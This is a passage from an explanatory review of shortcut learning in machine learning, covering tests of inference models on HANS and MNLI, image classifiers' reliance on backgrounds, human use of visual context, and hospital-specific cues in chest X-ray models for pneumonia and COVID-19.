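Elazar and colleagues present their conclusion as more cautious than Srikanth and Rudinger's, but the measurements are similar. RoBERTa changed 73.4% of its answers on MNLI in one study, and in the other a RoBERTa model of the same size correctly labeled about 76% to 78% of the SNLI examples edited to become neutral. In both studies, the model usually took account of the premise but failed to in roughly a quarter of the cases tested.

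GPT-3 gave the most surprising result. Elazar and colleagues put a few solved examples, called demonstrations, in this language model's prompt instead of training it on each dataset. As they raised the number of MNLI demonstrations from zero to nine, its accuracy on ordinary test examples rose from 53.7% to 77.4%, but its attentiveness fell from 92.9% to 62.0%. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this fall, most of which came with the first three demonstrations. On RTE and the paraphrase datasets, attentiveness stayed close to 100%.

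They suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised MNLI's test examples. Memorisation alone does not explain why the same model was attentive without demonstrations, although seeing the format in demonstrations might help it recall the test examples. GPT-3 may also have favoured the "neutral" label when it had no demonstrations, which would lower its accuracy and raise its attentiveness.

A high attentiveness score is weak evidence of good reasoning, because two random sentences rarely share many words. As Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, a model that follows the overlap rule would reject nearly all swapped pairs and still fail on HANS. The low scores on MNLI are more informative, but they may overstate how much a model relies on the hypothesis in ordinary pairs. MNLI's writers saw the premise when they wrote each hypothesis, so the training data contain few unrelated pairs, and a model may handle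 such pairs badly for that reason.

### When the edits add a new difficulty

Joshi and colleagues compared two tests for the overlap rule, HANS and a subset of MNLI's held-out examples in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. The table shows accuracy on the examples where the hypothesis does not follow.

| Model | HANS | MNLI examples with high overlap |
|---|---|---|
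| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large appears to rely heavily on overlap when tested on HANS, but hardly at all when tested on the MNLI examples. Joshi and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to grammar, since HANS contains many constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences that begin with "probably". Any test that keeps the shortcut the same but changes the correct label must also change something else in the example, and a model can fail because it does not understand that other change.

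However, unfamiliar grammar cannot be the whole explanation. One HANS template pairs a premise like "The senators mentioned the artist" with the hypothesis "The artist mentioned the senators". Both sentences have simple grammar, yet the BERT model that McCoy and colleagues tested got none of these pairs right.

The MNLI subset may also be too easy. About half of the training examples that contradict the overlap rule have a negation only in the premise, and if the held-out examples are similar, a model could use the negation to find the answer. The 80% threshold also allows the hypothesis to contain a new word that indicates the answer. One of the two scores for RoBERTa-large may therefore be too high and the other too low.

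A test set can separate reliance on overlap from poor understanding of grammar if it varies overlap and grammar independently. Four hypotheses are enough to do this for the premise "The senators were helped by the managers".

| | Words from the premise | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows** | The managers helped the senators | The bosses assisted the lawmakers |
| **Does not follow** | The senators helped the managers | The lawmakers assisted the bosses |

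A model that relies on overlap accepts both hypotheses in the first column and rejects both in the second. A model that handles the synonyms but not the passive may accept all four. Only a model that handles both will accept the top row and reject the bottom one. HANS contains just the first column, where the first two models give the same answers. Retraining does not distinguish them either. BERT scored almost 100% on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added similar sentences to its training data, but those sentences both taught the grammar and discouraged the overlap rule.

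Editors also need to avoid adding new difficulties where possible. Gardner and colleagues advise this, though some of their own edits added reasoning steps to questions in DROP, a reading dataset that requires arithmetic. The model's score on DROP fell from 79.9 to 54.2 after the edits. The extra steps were probably not the main cause, since the model scored 67.5 on those questions and only 47.3 on questions where the editors had changed the order of events. Gardner and colleagues could compare the two groups because they had recorded the type of each edit.

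People who have not seen the intended labels should answer the edited examples, because otherwise a wrong label will count as a model's error. The check on SNLI shows how often a plausible assumption about labels can be wrong. Examples with the same shortcut should also cover every label, because a model that always answers "neutral" would pass a test in which neutral is always correct. Gardner and colleagues add that editors should not look at a model's answers while they work, because they would tend to collect mistakes peculiar to that model.

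Finally, testers should train the model more than once. In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) trained BERT five times from different random starting points and tested each copy for social stereotypes. The copies averaged 68.9% on one measure of religious stereotypes, with a standard deviation of 8.0 points, while their accuracy on a sentiment task varied by only 0.3 points. These tests did not involve edited inference examples, but HANS scores also vary between runs. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT three times with one method meant to reduce its reliance on shortcuts, and the standard deviation was 2.9 points on HANS and 0.15 on MNLI.

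### Finding shortcuts automatically

All of these tests begin with a shortcut that a researcher already suspects. UNMASK, the automated search by Ravuru and Srivastava, also uses language models to propose the shortcuts. GPT-4o reads batches of unlabelled examples, describes surface patterns in them, and writes a line of code to detect each pattern. On 5,000 MNLI examples this produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed. The program then tested whether each pattern was associated with a label, repeated the test on separate examples, and selected ten patterns.

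The next step checks whether a trained model uses these patterns. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, the detection code confirms the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks whether the label is still correct. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as exploited by the trained model if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

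BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa exploited six, and the result was the same in three training runs. The largest effect came from premises and hypotheses that share more than two words. Removing this overlap lowered BERT's probability of entailment by 15.0 points. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by 7.9 points.

These edits keep the label and remove the shortcut, so they have the opposite weakness to HANS. An editor who removes the overlap has to use synonyms, which can make the inference harder. Some edits may also change the label slightly. A reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits, from MNLI and a collection of online comments, kept the correct label. Of the 50 from MNLI, five were doubtful, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". If one edit in ten made the pair neutral, even a perfect model's probability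 for the old label would fall by about ten points on average, as much as several of the reported effects. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the edits can't hold everything else fixed. The edits also often remove several patterns at once, so each figure is an upper limit on the effect of the single pattern.

Three of the patterns affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both models received the same edited examples. This difference is better evidence, because faulty edits would probably have affected both models. A correlation in the dataset can therefore mislead one model while barely affecting another.

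Ravuru and Srivastava draw a similar lesson from the pattern most strongly linked to a label, in which the premise contains a word like "always" and the hypothesis contains a word like "never". Its odds ratio was 10.01, but neither model passed the threshold for exploiting it. This is weak evidence that the models ignore the pattern, because the test had only 27 pairs of original and edited examples, and BERT's average drop was 7.4 points, larger than its drop for two of the patterns that counted as exploited.

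As a control, the researchers applied the method to sentiment words in film reviews, which they regard as legitimate evidence. BERT exploited none of the five patterns they could test in one dataset and none of the eight in another. But an editor who removes "terrible" from a negative review and keeps the review negative must leave or add other negative wording. The result therefore shows only that BERT does not depend on particular words. It may still use sentiment words in general.

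On the online comments, where the task is to detect toxic ones, both models exploited all ten selected patterns. Removing terms for race or ethnicity, along with any other patterns present, lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 46.3 points in one training run. The largest drop, 66.8 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". BERT therefore relies on both kinds of word, though only the insults are good evidence that a comment is toxic.

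## What rearranged images show about backgrounds

Removing one pattern from a sentence often removes others, but the parts of a photograph are easier to separate. A program can cut an animal out of one picture and paste it into another, changing only the scenery. If a classifier recognises a dog on a lawn but not the same dog on a coral reef, this suggests that it relied on the lawn.

However, pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old scenery around the object, and the object may be the wrong size for its new surroundings. These flaws could cause errors even in a classifier that didn't use backgrounds, so comparing pasted images with untouched photographs tends to overstate the effect of the background.

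Researchers can control for this by making two sets of composites. In one, each object gets a background from another picture of its own class, so a dog lands where a different dog once stood. In the other, the background comes from a randomly chosen class. Both sets have cutting marks, but only in the first does the scenery still predict the label. The difference in accuracy measures how much the classifier relies on that link:

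$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on same-class backgrounds} - \text{accuracy on random backgrounds}$$

The control is imperfect, because a dog may also match another dog's lawn better in lighting and scale than it matches a reef.

### Nine kinds of object on swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) used this control to measure how much image classifiers rely on backgrounds. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, fish and vehicle.

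They first measured how much the backgrounds alone reveal about the label, much as a hypothesis-only baseline does for sentence pairs. They deleted the objects and trained networks on what remained. These networks reached roughly 40% to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. In one version, they filled each hole with copies of the surrounding scenery. They didn't use a neural network for this because it might have learned to fill a hole in a flower with an insect. The size of the hole still reveals something about the label, since a network trained only on objects against black, without any scenery, scored about 23% on these images.

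The table gives the accuracy of one type of network, ResNet-50, after training on three versions of the dataset.

| Training images | Ordinary photographs | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% |
| Composites with same-class backgrounds | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% |
| Composites with random backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% |

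The network trained on ordinary photographs lost 32.4 points of accuracy when its test objects were moved to random backgrounds. It also lost 12.2 points on same-class backgrounds, which still matched the label. The background gap is the difference, 20.2 points, so without the same-class control, the test would have overstated the network's reliance on backgrounds by about 60%.

The gap was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on a larger collection of the same nine classes, and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more training data explained much of this difference. They also found that networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to extract more information from backgrounds alone but have smaller gaps. A network can therefore become better at using context while also becoming less easily misled by it.

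In the paper's most striking result, 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made a network answer with the background's class. This is a worst case, and a long search will find even rare failures. If each background had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the error, trying 3,000 backgrounds on each object would produce at least one error for 95% of objects. The more worrying result is that a single insect background could make a network answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects.

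Xiao and colleagues also report that the network needed the background to classify about 35% of the images, meaning that it was right about the original photograph but wrong when the same object was on a random background. This is a loose definition of need, because a random background can mislead the network and the pasting itself causes errors. The original background caused an error in only about 3% of cases, where the network got the photograph wrong but the random-background version right.

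Training on random backgrounds nearly closed the gap. Xiao and colleagues put the gain on mismatched images at 17.3 points, although their full results, shown in the table, imply 18.0. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 12.7 points, but most of that loss probably came from training on composites rather than from discarding useful context. Training on same-class composites, where the background still predicts the label, lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 10.9 points, as the table's middle row shows. Removing the link between background and label may therefore account for only about two points of the loss.

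### Measuring how badly an object and a background match

A random background may closely match an object or be absurd for it. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) built the ImageNet-OOC1k benchmark in *How Far Is Too Far?* to grade this mismatch. They erased known objects from photographs, filled the gaps with software, and checked each result by eye. They then pasted objects from 918 classes onto 260 of these backgrounds to make about 954,000 composites. They ranked each inserted object by its distance from the class of the erased one, so another bird counts as near on a background that originally showed a hen.

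All 35 models tested became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points across models between the 25 nearest classes and the 25 farthest, with an average drop of 14.5. In a separate test, six representative models lost 12 to 16 points when objects appeared on black, white or random noise instead of in their original photographs. This second test did not control for marks left by cutting out the objects, or for the strangeness of an object on a blank background.

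The six models also identified the erased object from the background alone in 13.3% of cases, against 0.1% by chance. About a quarter of their wrong predictions were among the 25 classes nearest to the erased object's class, compared with about 3% when Bersch and colleagues shuffled the labels.

The measure of distance comes from classifiers, which creates a risk of circularity. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of weights for each class, and multiplying these weights by the features of an image gives the score for that class. If *u<sub>i</sub>* and *u<sub>j</sub>* are the weights for two classes, the distance between them is

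$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

Bersch and colleagues measured this distance in ten classifiers, put the results on a common scale, and averaged them. Two classes are close if their weights are similar, so whatever raises the score of one tends to raise the score of the other. Scenery that suggests a hen will therefore also raise the scores of classes near "hen", and part of the decline may follow from how the measure works. Eight of the ten classifiers were also among the 35 models tested.

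Models from families that were not used to build the measure still lost 13.3 points on average. The decline was 12.0 points when the researchers derived the distances from new classifiers trained on top of three other image networks. These results rule out a peculiarity of the original ten classifiers, but not the more general problem, since every measure here comes from a classifier trained to separate ImageNet's classes.

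Other definitions of distance gave different results. When Bersch and colleagues compared example pictures directly, using features from one of the same three networks, accuracy fell, then rose to about two points above its starting value. Distances in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, also gave a U-shaped curve. The steady decline holds only for distance as classifiers measure it, although the paper's title refers to "semantic distance". The researchers accept this limit and add that nobody has compared their measure with human judgements of similarity.

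Marks left by cutting out the objects explain little of the decline. The researchers recorded 18 properties of each composite, including the object's position and size, and none was more than weakly related to distance. After they controlled for position, size and the difficulty of particular objects and backgrounds, accuracy still fell by 9.9 points. They could not fully separate mismatches in meaning from mismatches in appearance, such as lighting that doesn't suit the scene.

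On 76 of the 260 backgrounds, objects became easier to recognise as the distance grew, the opposite of the average trend. Most of the strong declines came from natural scenes such as forests and rivers, while the reversals were more common in human surroundings such as rooms and streets. Bersch and colleagues hypothesise that this is because a wider range of objects looks in place in a street than in a forest.

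In some of the errors, the model had found the object. One of the networks divides each picture into 196 patches and combines them into an answer. On certain composites, many individual patches indicated the right class, but the combined answer was wrong. Bersch and colleagues wrote a rule that sometimes replaced the network's top answer with its second choice, for instance when the patches supporting the second choice formed a more compact group. The rule corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. Most of the decline still came from failures to find the object.

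### Objects that detectors overlook

The classifiers in these experiments give one answer per picture, whereas an object detector has to locate and name each object. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five detectors on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. For the main comparison, they took 1,079 pictures with a single object and replaced the backgrounds with natural scenery that contained no detectable objects.

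The number of missed objects rose by between 90% and 227%, while false detections fell by 33% to 61%. The detectors mostly overlooked objects instead of mislabeling them. Lowering the confidence required for a detection recovered only some of the missed objects. The increases look large partly because they are relative to the original number of misses. A detector that goes from missing 5 objects in a hundred to missing 15 has a 200% increase in misses but still finds 85.

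Zlotnikov and colleagues graded the match between object and scene by how often the two occur together, using a version of pointwise mutual information that runs from −1 to 1. Pizza and a pizzeria score 0.87, while pizza and a Zen garden score −0.18. The detectors did best in the middle of the range, where object and scene occur together about as often as chance would predict. The share of objects for which they proposed any suitable location fell by 22.5% in the least compatible fifth of cases, 3.6% in the middle fifth and 9.9% in the most compatible fifth. The researchers suggest that a familiar scene comes with narrow expectations about lighting, size and position, which a pasted object may violate.

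A similar pattern appeared in unedited COCO photographs. Average precision, which measures how well a detector finds objects and avoids false detections, was 23% to 35% lower in the least compatible fifth than in the middle fifth, and 6% to 14% lower in the most compatible fifth. These photographs have no cutting marks, but the comparison doesn't control for differences between the objects, which may be smaller or more crowded in some kinds of scene than in others.

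Zlotnikov and colleagues also count rotating an object within its own scene as a change of context, and rotation raised misses by 93.5% on average. This test is less convincing as a measure of context because a rotated object also looks different, so the detectors might have missed it against any background.

They also retrained one detector after adding about 11,000 altered pictures, roughly 9% of the training set. It missed 9% to 21% fewer objects in ordinary photographs, depending on the type of alteration, and its average precision improved slightly. The ImageNet-9 network that lost accuracy on ordinary photographs had trained only on composites, which may explain the difference.

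### Skis without a skier

Context includes other objects as well as scenery. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, found that skis appear with a person in 2,209 pictures in the COCO-Stuff dataset and without a person in only 29. To find such pairs, they divided a classifier's average predicted probability for an object when its companion was present by the average when the companion was absent. For the 20 objects with the largest ratios, they measured average precision on pictures with and without the companion.

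| Training method | With companion | Without companion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.2 | 24.5 |
| Delete training pictures that show both | 28.7 | 28.4 |
| Give more weight to the rare pictures | 60.8 | 30.4 |
| Split the network's features | 66.0 | 28.8 |

The drop from 66.2 to 24.5 probably exaggerates the effect of the missing companion. The researchers chose these objects because the classifier did badly on them without their companions, and they note that pictures without the companions vary more in viewpoint. Average precision also tends to be lower when the target pictures are rarer.

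Deleting the pictures that show both objects severely reduced performance in the ordinary case, as expected, since it would remove about 99% of the pictures of skis. The last method divides the network's features into two halves. The rare pictures of an object on its own train only one half, while the other pictures train both, so the network can still learn to use the companion object when it is present. This method improved performance by 4.3 points on objects shown alone, with almost no loss on the rest.

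Scenery and nearby objects can also lead models to report objects that aren't there. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, asked four vision-language models, including GPT-5, whether particular objects were present in a picture. On 50 questions whose answers fitted the scene, the models had F<sub>1</sub> scores between 96 and 100. The researchers then kept the pictures but asked about different objects, such as an unexpected vehicle at a baseball field, or a sheep in a field that contained only a cow. The scores fell to about 60, not far above the 50 expected from guessing.

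Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty cannot explain the fall, because the pictures were the same. But the objects differed, and a vehicle behind a baseball game may be harder to see than the bat. Their larger benchmark, on which GPT-5 scored 78.6, has a related problem, because it chooses the objects that are present from those that take up less of the picture.

They explain the errors as a conflict between weak evidence from the object and strong expectations from the scene. But when the evidence from the object is weak, relying on the scene is often sensible. For example, a small pale blur above a baseball field is probably a ball, even if a benchmark is built from the pictures in which it isn't.

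### The case for keeping the background

In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) object to calling every link between object and background spurious. The owners standing beside a dog may be the best clue to which dog it is. A spectacled bear is hard to identify when something covers the markings on its face, but the habitat narrows the choice. In *Context in object detection*, a review of more than 265 publications, Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues (2025) give the example of a blurred keyboard, which is hard to identify in isolation but easy to infer from the monitor behind it and the mouse beside it.

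Backgrounds can also mislead. Janouskova and colleagues show a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the snow suggests a snow leopard. In a generated picture of a dolphin on the moon, the background is no evidence of what the animal is.

Their solution is to classify the picture twice, once as a whole and once after cropping it to the object, and to keep one of the two answers. A detector proposes boxes that may contain an object and gives each box *k* a score *w<sub>k</sub>* for how likely this is. A classifier then labels the contents of each box with confidence *p<sub>k</sub>*. The method picks the box with the highest product of the two numbers and uses its label if

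$$w_k\,p_k > w_1\,p_F$$

where *w*<sub>1</sub> is the highest score of any box and *p<sub>F</sub>* is the classifier's confidence in its label for the whole picture. Otherwise the method uses the label for the whole picture.

If the detector proposes only one box, *w<sub>k</sub>* equals *w*<sub>1</sub> and the method uses the more confident label. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier labels a tight crop of a car "plug" with 46% confidence and the whole picture "car" with 80%, so the context determines the final label. In another, it labels the crop "apple" with 99% confidence and the whole picture "tennis ball" with 89%, so the final label comes from the object alone.

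The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a modern image classifier, on several test sets. For the fungi and the dog breeds, Janouskova and colleagues trained separate versions on whole pictures and on crops.

| Test pictures | Whole picture | Object only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Animals on common backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
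| Household objects in unusual positions and places (ObjectNet) | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Fungi | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| Dog breeds whose backgrounds change after training | 37.9% | 94.3% | 83.0% |

Context helped most clearly with the fungi, where cropping lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Fungal species grow in particular surroundings, and several specimens often appear together, so the rest of the picture contains evidence of the species. Part of the loss may instead come from the detector, which located fungi less precisely than other objects. For SigLIP2, a model that matches pictures with text, cropping lowered accuracy by 5.0 points even on ImageNet, and the combination recovered the loss.

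The gains from cropping are harder to interpret, because cropping to the object enlarges it as well as removing the background. Janouskova and colleagues also tried an ordinary centre crop, which trims the edges of a picture regardless of where the object is and leaves much of the background. This raised accuracy on the household objects to 37.5%, most of the way to the 39.3% reached by cropping to the object. For animals on rare backgrounds, the centre crop reached 76.7% and the object crop 77.6%. On these two test sets, the size of the object in the frame may matter more than the removal of a misleading background.

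A weakness of the rule is that it uses confidence as a guide to correctness. In the dog breed test, each breed had its own type of background during training and a different one during testing. The whole-picture classifier evidently remained confident in many of its wrong answers, and the combination was 11 points less accurate than the object alone. The rule cannot detect whether the classifier has learned to rely on a particular background.

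### How people use the rest of the picture

People benefit more from context when an object is harder to see. In *Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019), volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then typed a word for a marked object. When they could see only the area inside a tight box around the object, they correctly named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Showing the whole picture multiplied their accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects, to about 66%, and by 1.1 for the largest, to about 74%. A neural network that Zhang and colleagues designed for the task showed a similar but weaker pattern, with factors of 2.5 and 1.05.

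People also make mistakes when the context is wrong. When Zhang and colleagues pasted objects into a different kind of picture, volunteers identified them less accurately than when they saw the objects with no background. A matching background helped with small objects, but less than the original background did, perhaps partly because of unnatural edges around the pasted objects.

Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020), in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, showed similar composites to 40 people and to networks with 6 to 152 layers. The people saw each image for 32 milliseconds, then a pattern that interrupts further visual processing. They recognised objects best on white, less well on matching backgrounds and worst on mismatched ones. The networks also did worst on mismatched backgrounds, but they recognised objects on matching backgrounds at least as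 well as on white. Mismatched backgrounds impaired recognition less in deeper networks.

The researchers then added visual noise to the objects. The networks lost little accuracy when the background matched the object and a lot when it did not, so they were relying on the background when the object was hard to see. Adding noise to a mismatched background, rather than to the object, improved their answers. These scores can't be fairly compared with people's, because the networks saw larger objects that were always in the centre of the picture.

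Part of the benefit people get from context may come from guessing. *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* (2021) recounts that early experiments asked people to choose between fixed answers, and critics objected that the results could reflect a bias in how people responded. Someone who answers "fire hydrant" whenever a street appears will often be right without having seen the hydrant any better. Later experiments let people name the object freely, but they can still guess from the street.

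Cutting marks can't explain every effect on people either. In *Neural oscillations and top-down connectivity are modulated by object-scene congruency* (2025), participants saw a scene, then a blank screen, then an object on its own. They recognised objects faster after scenes they judged to match than after neutral or mismatched ones.

### Why a fall in accuracy does not prove bias

With the same-class control, rearranged images can show that a classifier relies on the link between background and label, but a fall in accuracy doesn't show that this reliance is a mistake. Even a classifier that weighted every clue correctly for ordinary photographs would do worse on random backgrounds, because the test replaces real evidence with misleading evidence. In the calculation about cows and camels, grass was likewise sound evidence in one task and a source of error in another.

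The figures from ImageNet-9 show how much depends on the task. The network trained on ordinary photographs is 12.7 points better on such photographs than the network trained on random backgrounds, and 18.0 points worse on mismatched images. If *s* is the share of mismatched images in the task, the two are equally accurate when

$$12.7\,(1-s) = 18.0\,s, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad s \approx 0.41$$

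The network that relies on backgrounds is therefore more accurate unless more than about two in five images are mismatched. The share of mismatched images would probably be well below that in an app that sorts holiday photographs, but it might be higher in a program that labels advertisements full of pasted products. The harm from errors also matters. A car that overlooks a pedestrian in an unusual place does more harm than an app that mislabels a pet, so the car's developers might accept lower average accuracy to reduce such failures.

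Cases where the background overrides a clearly visible object are stronger evidence of a fault. If a classifier recognises an apple with 99% confidence in a crop but labels it a tennis ball in the full picture, few tasks would justify the second answer. Researchers can look for this failure by separately varying how visible the object is and how well the background matches it. If a classifier uses context properly, a mismatched background should affect its answer a good deal when the object is small or blurred, but very little when the object is large and sharp.

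## What data from several hospitals show

Medical datasets pick up misleading correlations in ordinary practice, unlike composite photographs, which researchers make for an experiment. Hospitals differ in their equipment and in how ill their patients are, so details of an X-ray that have nothing to do with the body can predict the diagnosis. Doctors also rightly use context such as a patient's age, sex and medical history, which makes it harder to say what a model should ignore.

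### How a scan reveals where it was taken

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to identify the hospital system that had produced a chest X-ray. It correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the scans from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and from Mount Sinai Hospital, and about 95.6% of those from a hospital network in Indiana. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Networks can also identify a scan's source without such obvious clues. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, cropped scans from four collections to a central patch of 8 by 8 pixels, and a network still identified the right collection 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

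Equipment varies within hospitals too. Zech and colleagues' network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable scans of ward patients from those of emergency patients without error. They later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency scans with inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% of scans) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the type of machine predicted the diagnosis.

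Compton and colleagues' figures for oedema, or fluid in the lungs, show how strong such a clue can be. The label applies to 26.0% of the scans in CheXpert, an American collection, and 1.2% of those in PadChest, a Spanish one. Suppose a scan shows a sign ten times as common in patients with oedema as in those without. The sign multiplies the odds of oedema by ten, which makes the probability 78% for a CheXpert patient and 11% for a PadChest patient.

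If the labels mean the same thing in both places, this reasoning is sound, because the frequency of a disease among a hospital's patients is real evidence. But that rate is the same for every patient there, so it cannot help identify which of them are ill. A model that treats resemblance to CheXpert scans as a sign of oedema would apply the wrong rate in a third hospital.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

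Zech and colleagues' main experiment used 158,323 scans. Pneumonia was marked on 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. The researchers trained networks to detect pneumonia and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random scan with the disease higher than a random scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

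| Training scans | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined scans but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The difference comes from comparisons between hospitals. Let *a* be the share of the pneumonia scans that come from Mount Sinai, and *b* the share of the other scans that do. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan has

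$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}$$

If the test scans have the same disease rates as the full collections, *a* is about 0.92 and *b* is about 0.20, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

They emphasise that the combined network's AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. But the difference in disease rates inflated the first figure, and 0.815 is slightly better than the network's score within Mount Sinai. It is also the best of the three results for Indiana, though all three are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 scans with pneumonia. The fall therefore shows that the combined test exaggerated the network's ability, not that adding a hospital made the network worse.

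Another of their experiments is better evidence of a shortcut. They repeatedly drew 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but changing each hospital's share of the cases. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new scans from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new scans from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana estimates have wide, overlapping margins of error, but the rise within the two training hospitals is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a clue.

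### Tracing the shortcut in COVID-19 models

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers combined X-rays of infected patients from one source with X-rays of uninfected people from another. In the formula, *a* is then 1 and *b* is 0, so a rule that only recognises the source gets a perfect AUC.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a dataset of this kind, with 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They built a second dataset from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, again with separate sources for the positive and negative images. DeGrave's 2024 dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, includes an expanded version of the study and reports the results. Networks trained on the first dataset had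 an AUC of 0.992 on new images from it and 0.76 on the Spanish images. For networks trained on the Spanish data, the AUC fell from 0.995 on new Spanish images to 0.70 on images from the first dataset.

To find out which parts of the images the networks were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, the corners of the image and the shoulders. The researchers then trained other networks to make positive images look negative and negative images look positive. These networks changed the lungs, as they should, but also added or removed markers and altered the edges of the image.

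Finally, the researchers edited the images by hand. In one example, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50% for the negative image, but fell only from above 99.9% to about 99% for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size generally had much less effect, and tests on a larger sample of images confirmed that the networks used the markers.

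DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the poor results on new data. One was that the labels meant different things in the two datasets, since images chosen for publication probably show clearer signs of disease than images of everyone with a positive laboratory test. But the performance gap remained when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Simpler networks also did no better on the new data.

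Cropping the images to remove most of the markers did not help, probably because the networks could use other differences between the sources. The researchers also built a third dataset, in which positive and negative images came from the same hospitals over the same period. Networks trained on it reached 0.80 on outside images, compared with 0.70, even though it had about a twentieth as many images as the second dataset. In an interview for the Physics World article *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images.

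*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports a similar difference between datasets. Image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This rules out those two shortcuts in the three curated collections, though they may contain others.

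Even the results on images from other hospitals may overstate how well the networks detect COVID-19. A larger share of men than women had COVID-19 in both of DeGrave and colleagues' first two datasets, and networks of the same design could identify a patient's sex almost perfectly on images from new hospitals. A network that used sex to help predict COVID-19 would therefore keep some of its accuracy on those images. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance. This is plausible, but they did not measure it directly, and a network's ability to learn a patient's sex does not prove that a COVID-19 model uses it.

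### Adding a second hospital's scans

Hospitals that supply scans of both healthy and ill patients can still differ in their disease rates. Compton and colleagues tested whether this matters using four collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest, each with 100,000 to 243,000 images. They treated each collection as one hospital and used nine labels: seven conditions, "any of these" and "no finding". For each label, they trained a model on one hospital's scans, added a second hospital's scans, and tested both versions on new scans from both hospitals. Four starting hospitals, three possible additions and nine labels made 108 combinations, and they trained each model three times.

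They divided the test scans into four groups, patients with and without the condition at each hospital, and recorded accuracy for the group where the model did worst. Adding training data from the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 combinations (43%), even though the model had then trained on scans from both hospitals used in the test. Larger datasets usually help, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the combined data cut to the size of the original. Worst-group accuracy then fell in 51% of combinations, which suggests that some of the earlier improvements came from having more scans.

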